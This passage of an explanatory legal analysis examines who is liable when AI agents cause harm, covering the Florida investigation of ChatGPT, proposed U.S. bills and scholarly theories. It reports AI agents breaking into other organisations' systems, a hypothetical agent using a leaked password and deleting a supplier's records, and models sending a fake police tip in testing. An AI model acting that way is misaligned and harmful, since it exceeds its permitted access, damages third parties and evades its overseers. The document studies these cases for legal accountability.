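In a Florida case, by contrast, the suspect allegedly wanted the crime and ChatGPT allegedly helped him. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, later opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. According to the newsletter Control Plane, prosecutors had reviewed logs in which ChatGPT allegedly advised the suspect on the type of gun, ammunition and tactics.

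Florida law treats a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if he had committed it. A prosecutor has to show that somebody committed the crime, that the defendant's words or acts helped or encouraged it, and that the defendant intended it to happen. A friend who answered the same questions, knowing what the answers were for and wanting the attack to succeed, could be guilty of murder.

OpenAI could dispute that ChatGPT really helped, since a lot of information about guns is easy to find. But help doesn't have to be essential to count, and the main obstacle to prosecution is intent. Only a human could have had that intent, and there is no public evidence that anybody at OpenAI read the conversations before the shooting. The company surely knows that some of its many users are planning violence, but that doesn't mean it wants them to succeed.

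The U.S. Supreme Court has twice refused to treat this kind of general knowledge as aiding and abetting, even in civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies because the terrorist group Islamic State used their platforms. The court held that the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided traffickers by continuing to supply dealers they allegedly knew were selling to the traffickers.

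Neither decision binds a Florida court applying Florida's criminal law. OpenAI's position is also worse than Twitter's in one way, because Twitter carried other people's messages, while ChatGPT wrote its own answers to the suspect's questions. That makes it easier to show that OpenAI's product helped him, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted him to kill.

In September, while the investigation was still under way, Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). He may simply want stronger powers, but the request suggests some doubt about whether the present law is enough.

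### The civil suit that followed

On 1 June 2026, before the criminal investigation had finished, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The suit relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI and Altman knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. To win, he must prove that OpenAI misled or mistreated consumers, but he need not prove that it wanted anyone to die.

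Florida's suit was the first by a state against Altman and his company. It is only a civil suit, but it names Altman himself, whereas large firms often settle without any case against their leaders.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. As evidence he cites the Hugging Face break-in and attempts by OpenAI's AI agents to hack US government websites. The motion also uses the company's own calls for limits on AI against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The injunction request is the latest major step in the case to become public. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to Boone.

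### When does a serious accident become a crime?

The amount of harm usually doesn't decide whether someone is guilty, but death is an exception, as the road cases showed. Suppose OpenAI's AI agents had entered a hospital's systems instead of Hugging Face's, and a patient had died because her drug records disappeared. The staff who set up the tests would have been no more careless than they were in July, but prosecutors could consider manslaughter.

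People died in Florida, so prosecutors there could also consider manslaughter by culpable negligence, meaning reckless disregard for human life. They would have to show how OpenAI's carelessness caused deaths that a gunman chose to inflict. Courts often treat a deliberate killing as breaking the causal link between an earlier careless act and the death.

Juries have sometimes convicted people for deaths they did not ask anyone to cause. In 2024, Michigan juries found Jennifer and James Crumbley guilty of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son shot and killed four students at his school. His parents had given him the gun. On the morning of the shooting, the school showed them a drawing he had made of a gun and a bleeding person, and they left him in class without telling anyone that he had access to a gun.

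The Crumbleys had a warning about a specific person on a specific day and could have acted on it, whereas OpenAI knew only that some of its users are dangerous. A comparable case against the company would need an employee who had read this suspect's questions, understood what he was planning and done nothing. The prosecutor would also have to show that the employee had a duty to act, which is clearer for a parent than for a company's safety employee.

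If an employee had read the words "arguably unauthorized" while the AI agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems and let them continue, the accident would likewise probably have become a crime. No employee did this, partly because the monitoring software wasn't running. OpenAI now requires that software for tests of its strongest models, so break-ins should become rarer, and the company will find it harder to say afterwards that nobody knew.

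## Which proposed laws would change who is charged or sued?

The companies whose AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026 are probably not liable under the CFAA, because it requires intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that nobody would be liable today if an AI agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He is nearly right about criminal law. In civil law, a careless company may already owe damages, but the victim has to prove the carelessness and often can't recover a purely financial loss.

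Four American proposals would narrow this gap. The Hawley–Murphy bill in the US Senate and a proposed Florida statute would create new crimes, while the CLAIM Act and the AI LEAD Act would only make it easier to sue. None was law in early December 2026. Any federal bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The case of the shop owner who had no warning is a good test for all four proposals. She told her AI agent to get a supplier's prices, "whatever it takes", and had no reason to expect it to log in with a leaked password. The agent did, and it then deleted records, which cost the supplier $200,000. Under existing law she is not guilty of hacking, and if the supplier wins a negligence claim against her, she has only $30,000 to pay it.

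### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the CFAA so that both operators and developers of AI agents face criminal penalties and civil claims for hacking. An operator is whoever puts the agent to work, so the term could cover a user or a deployer.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest summary of the US senators' bill on AI agent liability. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not set up reasonable safeguards against hacking. The knowledge condition would excuse few companies, because most AI agents that can write code and use a browser have some ability to hack. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is a negligence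 test, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company intended or expected a break-in.

The test for operators is harder to meet, though accounts of it differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make users liable for reckless deployment. The Taiwanese report describes an operator who *knows* that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss. The shop owner whose fellow shopkeeper had warned her knew of a risk and ignored it, so she could be convicted under a recklessness test. She might not be convicted under a knowledge test, because she did not know that a break-in would happen.

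The owner who had no warning would be safe under either wording, but her agent's developer would be at serious legal risk. The developer left out a $3 million password filter that would have prevented $20 million of harm a year, and a jury could easily find that unreasonable. The supplier could then sue the developer under the CFAA, which is almost impossible now because the Ninth Circuit treats the user as the one who accesses a website. A prosecutor could also charge the developer with a crime.

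The bill would let state attorneys general bring these cases alongside the federal government. Fifteen of them have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in, so some would probably use the power. They could not use it to prosecute the 2026 break-ins, because the US Constitution forbids applying new criminal laws to past conduct.

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* on 2 October that they had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had already done so.

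### Florida's proposed crime for AI companies

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to punish companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. His proposal, announced on 8 September, covers companies with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026). That includes developers and many deployers, but not someone who only gives the system a task.

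After a conviction, a court could fine the company, order it to compensate victims, appoint a monitor and suspend its business. Companies that ignored known loopholes in their systems would face criminal and civil liability. Uthmeier's office is still working on the proposal with Florida lawmakers, whose next regular session begins in March 2027.

Florida's accomplice law requires intent, which is the main obstacle in Uthmeier's investigation of ChatGPT. A new statute would therefore change little unless it required less than intent. Liability for ignoring a known loophole suggests that knowing about a weakness might be enough, though the required state of mind is still unsettled.

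Such a rule would suit a chatbot that helps a gunman, but it fits the shop owner's case poorly. Accomplice liability normally requires that someone else commit a crime. The owner who had no warning committed no crime, and her AI agent can't be guilty of one. Unless the final text treats the agent's act as a crime in itself, nobody would face prosecution.

### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Legislators publish discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their AI agents cause harm. A developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable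 care.

The CLAIM Act's effect is clearest when a developer has already taken the precautions negligence law requires. Suppose the shop owner's developer builds the $3 million filter, and it stops 90 of the 100 disasters a year. The other ten, at $200,000 each, still cost the victims $2 million. Under negligence law the developer would probably owe nothing for them, because its precautions were reasonable. The CLAIM Act would make it pay the $2 million, which would give it a reason to look for a better filter.

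In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these cases if reasonable care can't remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. The CLAIM Act's practical advantage for the victim is at least as important. To prove carelessness, the supplier has to obtain the developer's internal test results and pay experts to explain them. Under the Act, it would mainly have to prove that the agent caused its loss.

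In the case without a warning, the developer would be liable for the $200,000. The owner could still face an ordinary negligence claim, but the supplier would have little reason to pursue her $30,000.

### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would let people sue over an AI system much as they would over a faulty car. All its sanctions are civil. The claimant would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that one of these things caused the harm:

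- The developer did not take reasonable care over the system's design.
- The developer did not take reasonable care over its instructions and warnings.
- The system did not match an express promise that the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

For the last of these, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. A claim of careless design would normally require proof that a reasonable safer design existed, which in the shop owner's case is the filter. The developer could not argue that it never designed the agent to use leaked passwords, because the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product.

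The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the supplier would not have to argue that its deleted records were property. But the bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, and it defines "person", but not "individual", to include companies. The drafters may well have meant to include businesses, since the headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". As written, though, an incorporated supplier might be unable to sue under the bill and have to rely on state law.

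The shop owner counts as a deployer under this bill because the term covers anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes. She would be liable only if she had substantially modified the agent or intentionally used it contrary to its intended use. Finding prices is an intended use of a purchasing agent, so she could ask the court to dismiss the claim against her.

She would lose that protection if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The court could then hold her liable for everything the developer would have owed, although she had done nothing wrong. The bill would let her reclaim the money from the developer, but a bankrupt company may have none. The clause is meant to give victims somebody to sue, and it makes sense for a bank that chose an unreliable supplier. It is harsh on a small shop or a private user, and the sponsors could easily exempt them.

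Clauses in a developer's terms that waived users' rights, excluded a forum or unreasonably limited liability would also be unenforceable. The $600 liability cap in the owner's contract would probably fail if the agent's defects had harmed her own business, and a clause forcing her into private arbitration might fail too.

The bill would leave stronger state protections in place. The law firm Leake & Andersson writes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that it is unclear whether the Trump administration would support the bill.

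### The four proposals compared

The last row shows who would answer for the break-in and the deleted records when the shop owner had no warning.

| | Hawley–Murphy bill | Florida proposal | CLAIM Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Operators and developers of AI agents | Companies in practical control of an AI system | Developers of AI agents | Developers, and sometimes deployers, including users |
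| What triggers liability | Operator: reckless use, or knowledge that hacking damage will follow. Developer: no reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | The AI system takes part in a crime; state of mind unsettled | The agent harms a third party; no fault needed | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect; no fault needed for a defect |
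| Sanction | Criminal and civil | Criminal, with some civil liability | Civil | Civil |
| Main defences | Operator: unaware of the risk. Developer: reasonable safeguards | No practical control | The agent did not cause the harm | A deployer's substantial modification caused the harm; for warnings, the risk was obvious |
| Stage in December 2026 | Announced in October; not law | Early drafting | Discussion draft | In the Senate since 2025; not law |
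| No warning: who answers? | Developer, if its safeguards were unreasonable | Probably nobody | Developer | Developer, or the owner if the developer can't pay |

### Lawsuits, new rules or an exemption?

The White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that President Trump went further, saying the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

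On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did so after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

Existing law can't handle cases involving AI agents well while courts have settled so little about who is liable. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for harm their models contribute to, or whether users share the responsibility.

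The administration has also asked Congress to limit developers' liability through its National AI Legislative Framework. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes the framework as one of two proposals that could reshape the law on AI. According to The Fulcrum, developers would not be responsible under the framework when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits.

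Bessent's remark and the framework are compatible if "misuse" means that a user ordered the crime, as in the first version of the shop owner's story. But developers would have an incentive to read the word more broadly. The developer of the shop owner's agent could argue that "whatever it takes" was misuse. If a court agreed, the supplier would lose the only defendant able to pay it in full.

Republicans in Congress disagree about how far to protect developers. A 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would give developers immunity from civil claims when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. PYMNTS reports that developers would qualify only if they published key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. The theory is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can be responsible for using it. The bill would not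 apply to the shop owner, who is not a licensed professional.

By contrast, Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). AI companies also want an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making agreements with one another, and Hawley rejects that too. The exemption would let the companies coordinate, but it would not affect claims by people their agents had harmed.

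Europe has no close equivalent to these bills. The European Commission has withdrawn its AI Liability Directive. In England, the Law Commission is still reviewing whether product liability law suits software and AI.

### Should carelessness be a crime?

The strongest argument against the Hawley–Murphy bill is that it could punish a developer for ordinary carelessness. Even criminal negligence normally requires a gross failure of care. A developer that built a sensible but imperfect filter might be convicted because a jury thought, in hindsight, that it should have built a better one.

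Murphy replies that hacking is a crime and that the companies responsible, and their executives, must face punishment, which could include prison. The senators also argue that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Large civil damages would give a company much the same incentive, but criminal law adds the threat of prison for individuals.

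Past settlements suggest that senior executives at large firms would rarely face prosecution. The person most at risk might be the engineer who approved a test, while the company pays for a deferred prosecution agreement.

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that criminal law has a place but that its intent requirements were written for human perpetrators. He proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, with strict liability for serious injury or death. Another option would be to limit the criminal part of the Hawley–Murphy bill to recklessness and leave carelessness to the civil courts. Prosecutors could still charge a lab that saw its agents escape and resumed the tests without fixing the problem.

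### Would companies hide their incidents?

A company that expects lawsuits or charges has less reason to look for incidents and disclose them. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by voluntarily reviewing old test runs. If each discovery had exposed it to prosecution, its lawyers might have advised against the review. The "should have known" test in the Hawley–Murphy bill would reduce the benefit of not looking, but only if the break-in comes to light.

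Other bills would require disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the evidence, including model weights, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents promptly, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

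A duty to report works only if the consequences of breaking it are worse than those of the incident itself. Congress could also encourage honest reporting by keeping incident reports out of lawsuits, as it already does with the NTSB's crash reports. Victims could still use the underlying logs.

### Small developers and competition with China

Strict liability could be hard on small developers. Suppose a start-up's customers run 10,000 tasks a year, and on average one of them causes a $200,000 loss. A $3 million filter would cost far more than the harm it prevented, so under negligence law the start-up isn't careless for going without one and owes nothing. Under the CLAIM Act it would owe about $200,000 a year, or $20 a task, and might go out of business. A defender of the Act could answer that if the start-up doesn't pay for the loss, the supplier does, although it never chose to use the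 AI agent.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, would impose strict liability only on developers of the most advanced models and spare start-ups, deployers and end users. The institute compares advanced AI development to blasting and storing explosives, which stay dangerous even with safeguards. Its companion bill, based on product liability, would also void business contracts that shift these developers' liability onto others.

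Some of Hawley's fellow Republicans worry more broadly that any new burden on AI companies would help China. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said the country must keep innovating to avoid falling behind, and Senator Rick Scott made a similar point. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act reply, in a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee website, that the bill does not prescribe specific steps for building AI, so companies remain free to innovate but have a reason to do it safely.

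That is a fair answer about regulation but an incomplete one about cost, because a developer would still pay for every harmful defect. Limiting strict liability to the largest developers would reduce the cost to start-ups, but if an AI agent running on a small company's model deleted a supplier's records, for example, the supplier would still have to prove that somebody was careless.

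## What have scholars proposed for cases where no human is at fault?

No human was at fault in two of the earlier examples, the furniture retailer whose AI agent began saying "oak" unprompted and the shop owner who had no warning that her agent would use a leaked password. Legal scholars have argued about such cases for more than fifteen years, and some of their proposals go well beyond the current bills.

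### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases in which a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for blame. Manufacturers are normally responsible for their products because they control how the products behave. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can act in ways its manufacturer can't foresee, so society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

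In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies this to AI agents that can hire people. In one scenario, a user types "make me lots of money" and leaves. The AI agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and uses a freelance website to hire people who register the company and organise its meetings. The user is horrified when she returns. She didn't intend the crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the hired people may have thought they were working for an ordinary business.

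Krook considers five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired helpers would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on someone's knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no. These figures exaggerate the gap in accountability because five of the nine noes are for the AI agent, which can never be liable, and there is no gap when one person goes free but another is guilty. Krook also assumes that the developer couldn't have foreseen the pyramid scheme. That is harder to accept now that AI agents have broken rules to reach a goal in published tests, although such foresight would support a negligence claim, not a fraud charge.

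Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, define the problem more narrowly. A "Hard AI Crime" is one that a machine in effect commits when no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. They start with a real case from 2015, in which a program called Random Darknet Shopper had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for a Swiss art exhibition. The police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the drugs. This case was less hard because prosecutors could have looked at the people who supplied the bitcoin and hosted the exhibition.

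Abbott and Sarch then vary the case so that the program's job is to buy necessities for student rooms. It starts with Amazon, learns from what users write that other sites are cheaper and that students have a broad idea of "necessities", and buys Ecstasy. If its developers couldn't reasonably have foreseen this, they are not even guilty of negligence.

### Is there really a gap?

Some scholars think existing law can handle these cases because a human always chose to use the machine. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has never defined intent as a person's actual state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, and a Virginia court held him to the contract because his words and conduct had looked serious. Companies have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes that require intent. When two programs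 make a contract, the necessary intent comes from the decision to use the programs. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can attribute an AI agent's actions to the people behind it without making the agent a legal person.

This is convincing for contracts and for much of civil law. It is less convincing for crimes, because the rules that attribute guilt to a company start from a guilty human, and the furniture retailer didn't have one. It chose to use a sales agent, but nobody there chose to lie to customers. Gervais and Nay acknowledge this difficulty. They warn against turning criminal law into strict liability and favour a limited use of recklessness and endangerment offences.

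Another reply is that nobody should be punished if everyone took reasonable care, just as a healthy tree falling on a car is treated as an accident. Abbott and Sarch answer that some of the harm AI systems do is different because it can result from how an autonomous system makes its choices. They compare it to harm caused by a company's defective procedures, for which the law condemns the company even when no single employee is to blame.

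Victims may also be unable to discover who started an AI agent, even if a human was at fault. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) excerpts, points out that law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act with no identifiable human in that position.

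### Punishing the machine

The most radical answer is to convict the AI system. Its best-known defender is Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models of liability:

- Perpetration via another: the person who used the AI system is guilty, under the rule of innocent agency.
- Natural and probable consequence: a programmer or user is guilty under the rule from the *Luparello* case.
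- Direct liability: the AI system is itself guilty if it meets every element of the offence.

The first two models use rules that already exist for humans, while direct liability is new. Hallevy argues that criminal law defines an offence by an act and a state of mind, and that it already applies those definitions to companies. If an AI system does the act and its processing meets the law's definition of knowledge or intent, he sees "no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability".

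Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, labels Hallevy an AI "believer", but Hallevy is more hesitant in the preface to one of his books. He writes that perhaps no machine should be criminally liable yet, and that the "odd consequence" of machine liability is inevitable only if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are. On that reading, he is warning about loose definitions as much as arguing for putting software on trial.

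Abbott and Sarch see possible benefits in convicting an AI system. A conviction would publicly condemn the act, which might matter to victims. If the sentence were to switch off or reprogram a valuable system, its owner would have a reason to prevent further crimes. They also think a court could, in principle, get around the system's lack of a guilty mind. Experts could testify about whether the system was able to take a protected interest into account, such as another person's property, and gave it too little weight.

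But in a Hard AI Crime there is no human guilt to pass on to the machine, so legislators would have to invent a guilty mind for it, or create strict liability offences and declare that software can perform a voluntary act. They would also have to make it a legal person. Abbott and Sarch accept that this status could carry only duties, but they worry that rights would follow. American companies began with a short list of rights and now have constitutional protection for political spending. Punishing AI could also encourage people to treat it as more human, and trust it more, than they should.

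Krook adds a more basic difficulty, deciding what to punish. If a court bans the copy of the AI agent that broke the law, its user can open a new window and start another. If it bans the whole model, millions of people lose a tool because of what one copy did. One proposal that Krook discusses would group all of a user's AI agents into an "algorithmic corporation", which could make contracts, hold money and pay fines until it went bankrupt. The court could then take the corporation's money, but a user who expected trouble could keep very little in it, so a fine would not deter anyone.

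### A person who answers for the machine

Abbott and Sarch ultimately reject punishing AI because smaller changes to the law would bring most of the same benefits. They would start with new offences of using AI maliciously or recklessly, and perhaps of failing to design, test and monitor it responsibly. They oppose a general crime of building a system that might foreseeably do some serious harm, because every technology carries such a risk and most early developers of the internet would have been guilty.

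Offences like these still need a person who behaved badly. For the remaining cases, Abbott and Sarch propose a "Responsible Person" for each AI system. They considered a compulsory register but thought it would be a heavy burden, since even a simple program can do unexpected harm. An easier default rule would make the manufacturer or supplier the Responsible Person for a commercial product. For anything else it would be the owner, then the developer if there were no owner, then the user if nobody could identify a developer. Suppliers could not use their contracts to pass the role to consumers. A company that named an individual would have to choose an executive, so that it couldn't make a junior employee take the blame.

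The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the system, and neglecting that duty would be a crime. In the shop owner's case, the Responsible Person would be the software company. If the company had never tested what its AI agent does at a login page, a prosecutor could charge it for that failure without showing that anyone intended a break-in.

A smaller gap remains, because a Responsible Person who does everything properly is not guilty. Closing it would mean convicting the Responsible Person even when they were careful, and Abbott and Sarch have "serious reservations" about that because it punishes the innocent. In 2019 they also saw no need for it, since there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crimes. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made that second argument outdated, but they don't make it any fairer to convict someone who was careful.

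Other scholars would punish the creation of a risk whether or not any harm follows. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* identifies two main obstacles to prosecuting negligence: AI is hard to predict, and there are few settled standards of care. It examines new endangerment offences as one response. A legislature could, for example, make it a crime to skip fraud testing before releasing an AI agent that can spend money, whatever the agent later did. However, the legislature would have to decide in advance which risks are too great, while the products change every few months.

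### Judging people by what the machine did

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should not look for a guilty mind in AI. They say the law considers a defendant's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats online understood that the messages could frighten people, because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things. This concern does not apply to software, which has no freedom to protect and is never afraid to speak.

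Ayres and Balkin propose two substitutes for proof of a mental state. A court could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, a court could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin also propose a general principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

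Their main example is defamation. An American politician who sues over a false story has to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk. If a language model invents a criminal record for the politician, the claim would fail because the model has no such state of mind. Under the proposal, the court would treat the model like a defective product and ask whether its developer had tested it, filtered its output and fixed problems as they appeared. In the furniture retailer's case, the court would likewise presume that the AI agent meant customers to believe the tables were oak, then ask what the retailer had done to prevent it.

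Ayres and Balkin's reasoning depends on there being no human defendant whose liberty is at stake, but a criminal case nearly always has one. If failing to take reasonable care were enough for a conviction, the shop owner who forgot to write "don't use anyone else's login" could be found guilty of hacking and lose her freedom. The proposal is much safer in civil cases, which include their two worked examples, defamation and copyright.

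Mukherjee and Chang still look for human fault but want courts to use the AI system's behaviour as evidence. Their "Operational Agency" framework uses how persistently a system pursues a goal as a proxy for intent, what it predicts about the consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of who influenced what, linking the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer, the user and the AI agents.

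In the shop owner's case, the court would find that the AI agent looked for another way in when the login page stopped it. Its log might show that it had worked out that the password was someone else's. The agent had no filter to stop it from using other people's passwords. The graph would have one link from the owner's instruction to do "whatever it takes", and another from the developer's choice to omit the filter and train the agent to finish tasks.

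Mukherjee and Chang compare their framework to a Roman rule. Slaves had no legal personality, but a master who let a slave manage a fund was liable for the slave's deals up to the fund's value, or in full if he had ordered them. Their framework similarly uses the machine's conduct to determine how much the humans owe, and it can help a defendant whose safety design was good.

However, the three features are not equally useful as evidence. A court can learn a lot about the developer from an agent's safety design, because people chose it. It can learn much less from persistence, since a developer may have wanted an agent that keeps working on a difficult spreadsheet and ended up with one that also keeps trying to get past a password page. A jury that hears an expert call the agent's behaviour "goal-directed" may assume that a person had that goal. The framework is promising for proving carelessness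 in a civil case, but using it to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt could lead a court to attribute intent to someone who had none.

### Making the machine part of the company

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, has proposed treating a company's algorithms as its employees and also as part of its mind. A company would then no longer escape liability by automating a job. Tesco, for instance, could not argue that nobody judges a customer's age at an automated checkout.

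Treating an AI agent as an employee is not enough to make its employer liable. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out in a footnote that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong. The approach therefore needs a way to find the AI agent's own behaviour wrongful, which current law lacks. The presumed intentions that Ayres and Balkin suggest would provide one, so the two proposals work better together. If both were adopted, the furniture retailer would be guilty of fraud under the US rule as soon as its agent began to say "oak", even if its managers had tested the agent thoroughly. That would be harsh, and the retailer's shareholders would bear the cost.

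Treating the AI agent as part of the company's mind raises the question of where that mind ends. The retailer's chat logs may be stored on the developer's servers, along with a thousand other companies' logs. It seems reasonable to say that a company knows what its system reports to a manager, but much less reasonable to say that it knows every line of every conversation its software has had.

Australian law has a more cautious version, which Krook recommends for AI developers. Under legal scholar Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality", a company shows its state of mind through its systems, policies and practices. The High Court of Australia took a similar approach in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case about a college that had dropped checks protecting students from unwanted enrolments. According to one of the judgments, the acts of automated processes can count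 as the company's if they arise from a system that its senior people authorised.

This approach doesn't require finding a guilty employee. A lab that sets its AI agents hard targets, skips the tests and switches off the monitoring could count as reckless because of how it operates. Krook admits that both civil and criminal law would have to change before this covered AI agents generally. The approach also works badly when an AI agent does something nobody had seen before, because a company whose system included sensible tests has shown care rather than recklessness. It also doesn't cover users who have no company behind them.

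### Stricter duties for users and hired helpers

Krook's own proposals focus more on individuals, including the people an AI agent hires. Agents can already hire people through websites such as RentAHuman, where one agent advertised for somebody to meet its user, David, outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

The same method could split a bank robbery into harmless-looking jobs. One person rents a van, another drives it somewhere, and a third teaches the user to pick locks. A helper who knows nothing of the plan is an innocent instrument and commits no crime, while one who guesses the truth and decides not to ask may be wilfully blind. If the user has hidden their identity, the helper may be the only human the police can find. Krook notes that the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the helper responsible, which is Elish's moral crumple zone in a new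 setting.

Krook would make users and helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would create an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safety measures. Helpers might also come to have a duty to check suspicious jobs, such as a request to receive a large sum of money. Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, by analogy with chemical manufacturers. Krook argues that strict liability makes people careful, and that people can guard against a risk everybody knows about.

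Krook compares users to keepers of dangerous animals under the Animals Act 1971, an English law. Like the comparison with an escaped tiger, this analogy supports strict civil liability much better than criminal conviction, because the Act only makes keepers pay damages.

The "common knowledge" approach has a problem too. If everybody eventually knows that AI agents sometimes use passwords they shouldn't, the owner who wrote "don't use anyone else's login" and checked the log every evening would be as liable as the one who wrote "whatever it takes". Until then, neither would be liable, and Krook concedes that rare, random misbehaviour may never become well known. The offence of bypassing safety measures is fairer because it punishes a deliberate act, though it would need an exception for researchers. It doesn't help in cases where no human is at fault, since a person who bypasses safety measures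 to commit a crime is already at fault.

### Building AI agents that refuse

All these proposals apply after the harm is done. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents to be designed not to commit crimes, at least where the stakes are high. They contrast "law-following AI" with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and treat the law only as a risk to manage. A henchman would avoid a crime that is easy to detect, because its user might get into trouble, but would commit one it could get away with.

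One proposal would have the law put duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Developers would then have to design AI agents to meet those duties even when a user orders otherwise. A government agency might have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it. Outside government, courts could fine people who build or use AI agents that will break the law on a user's orders, or make them pay damages.

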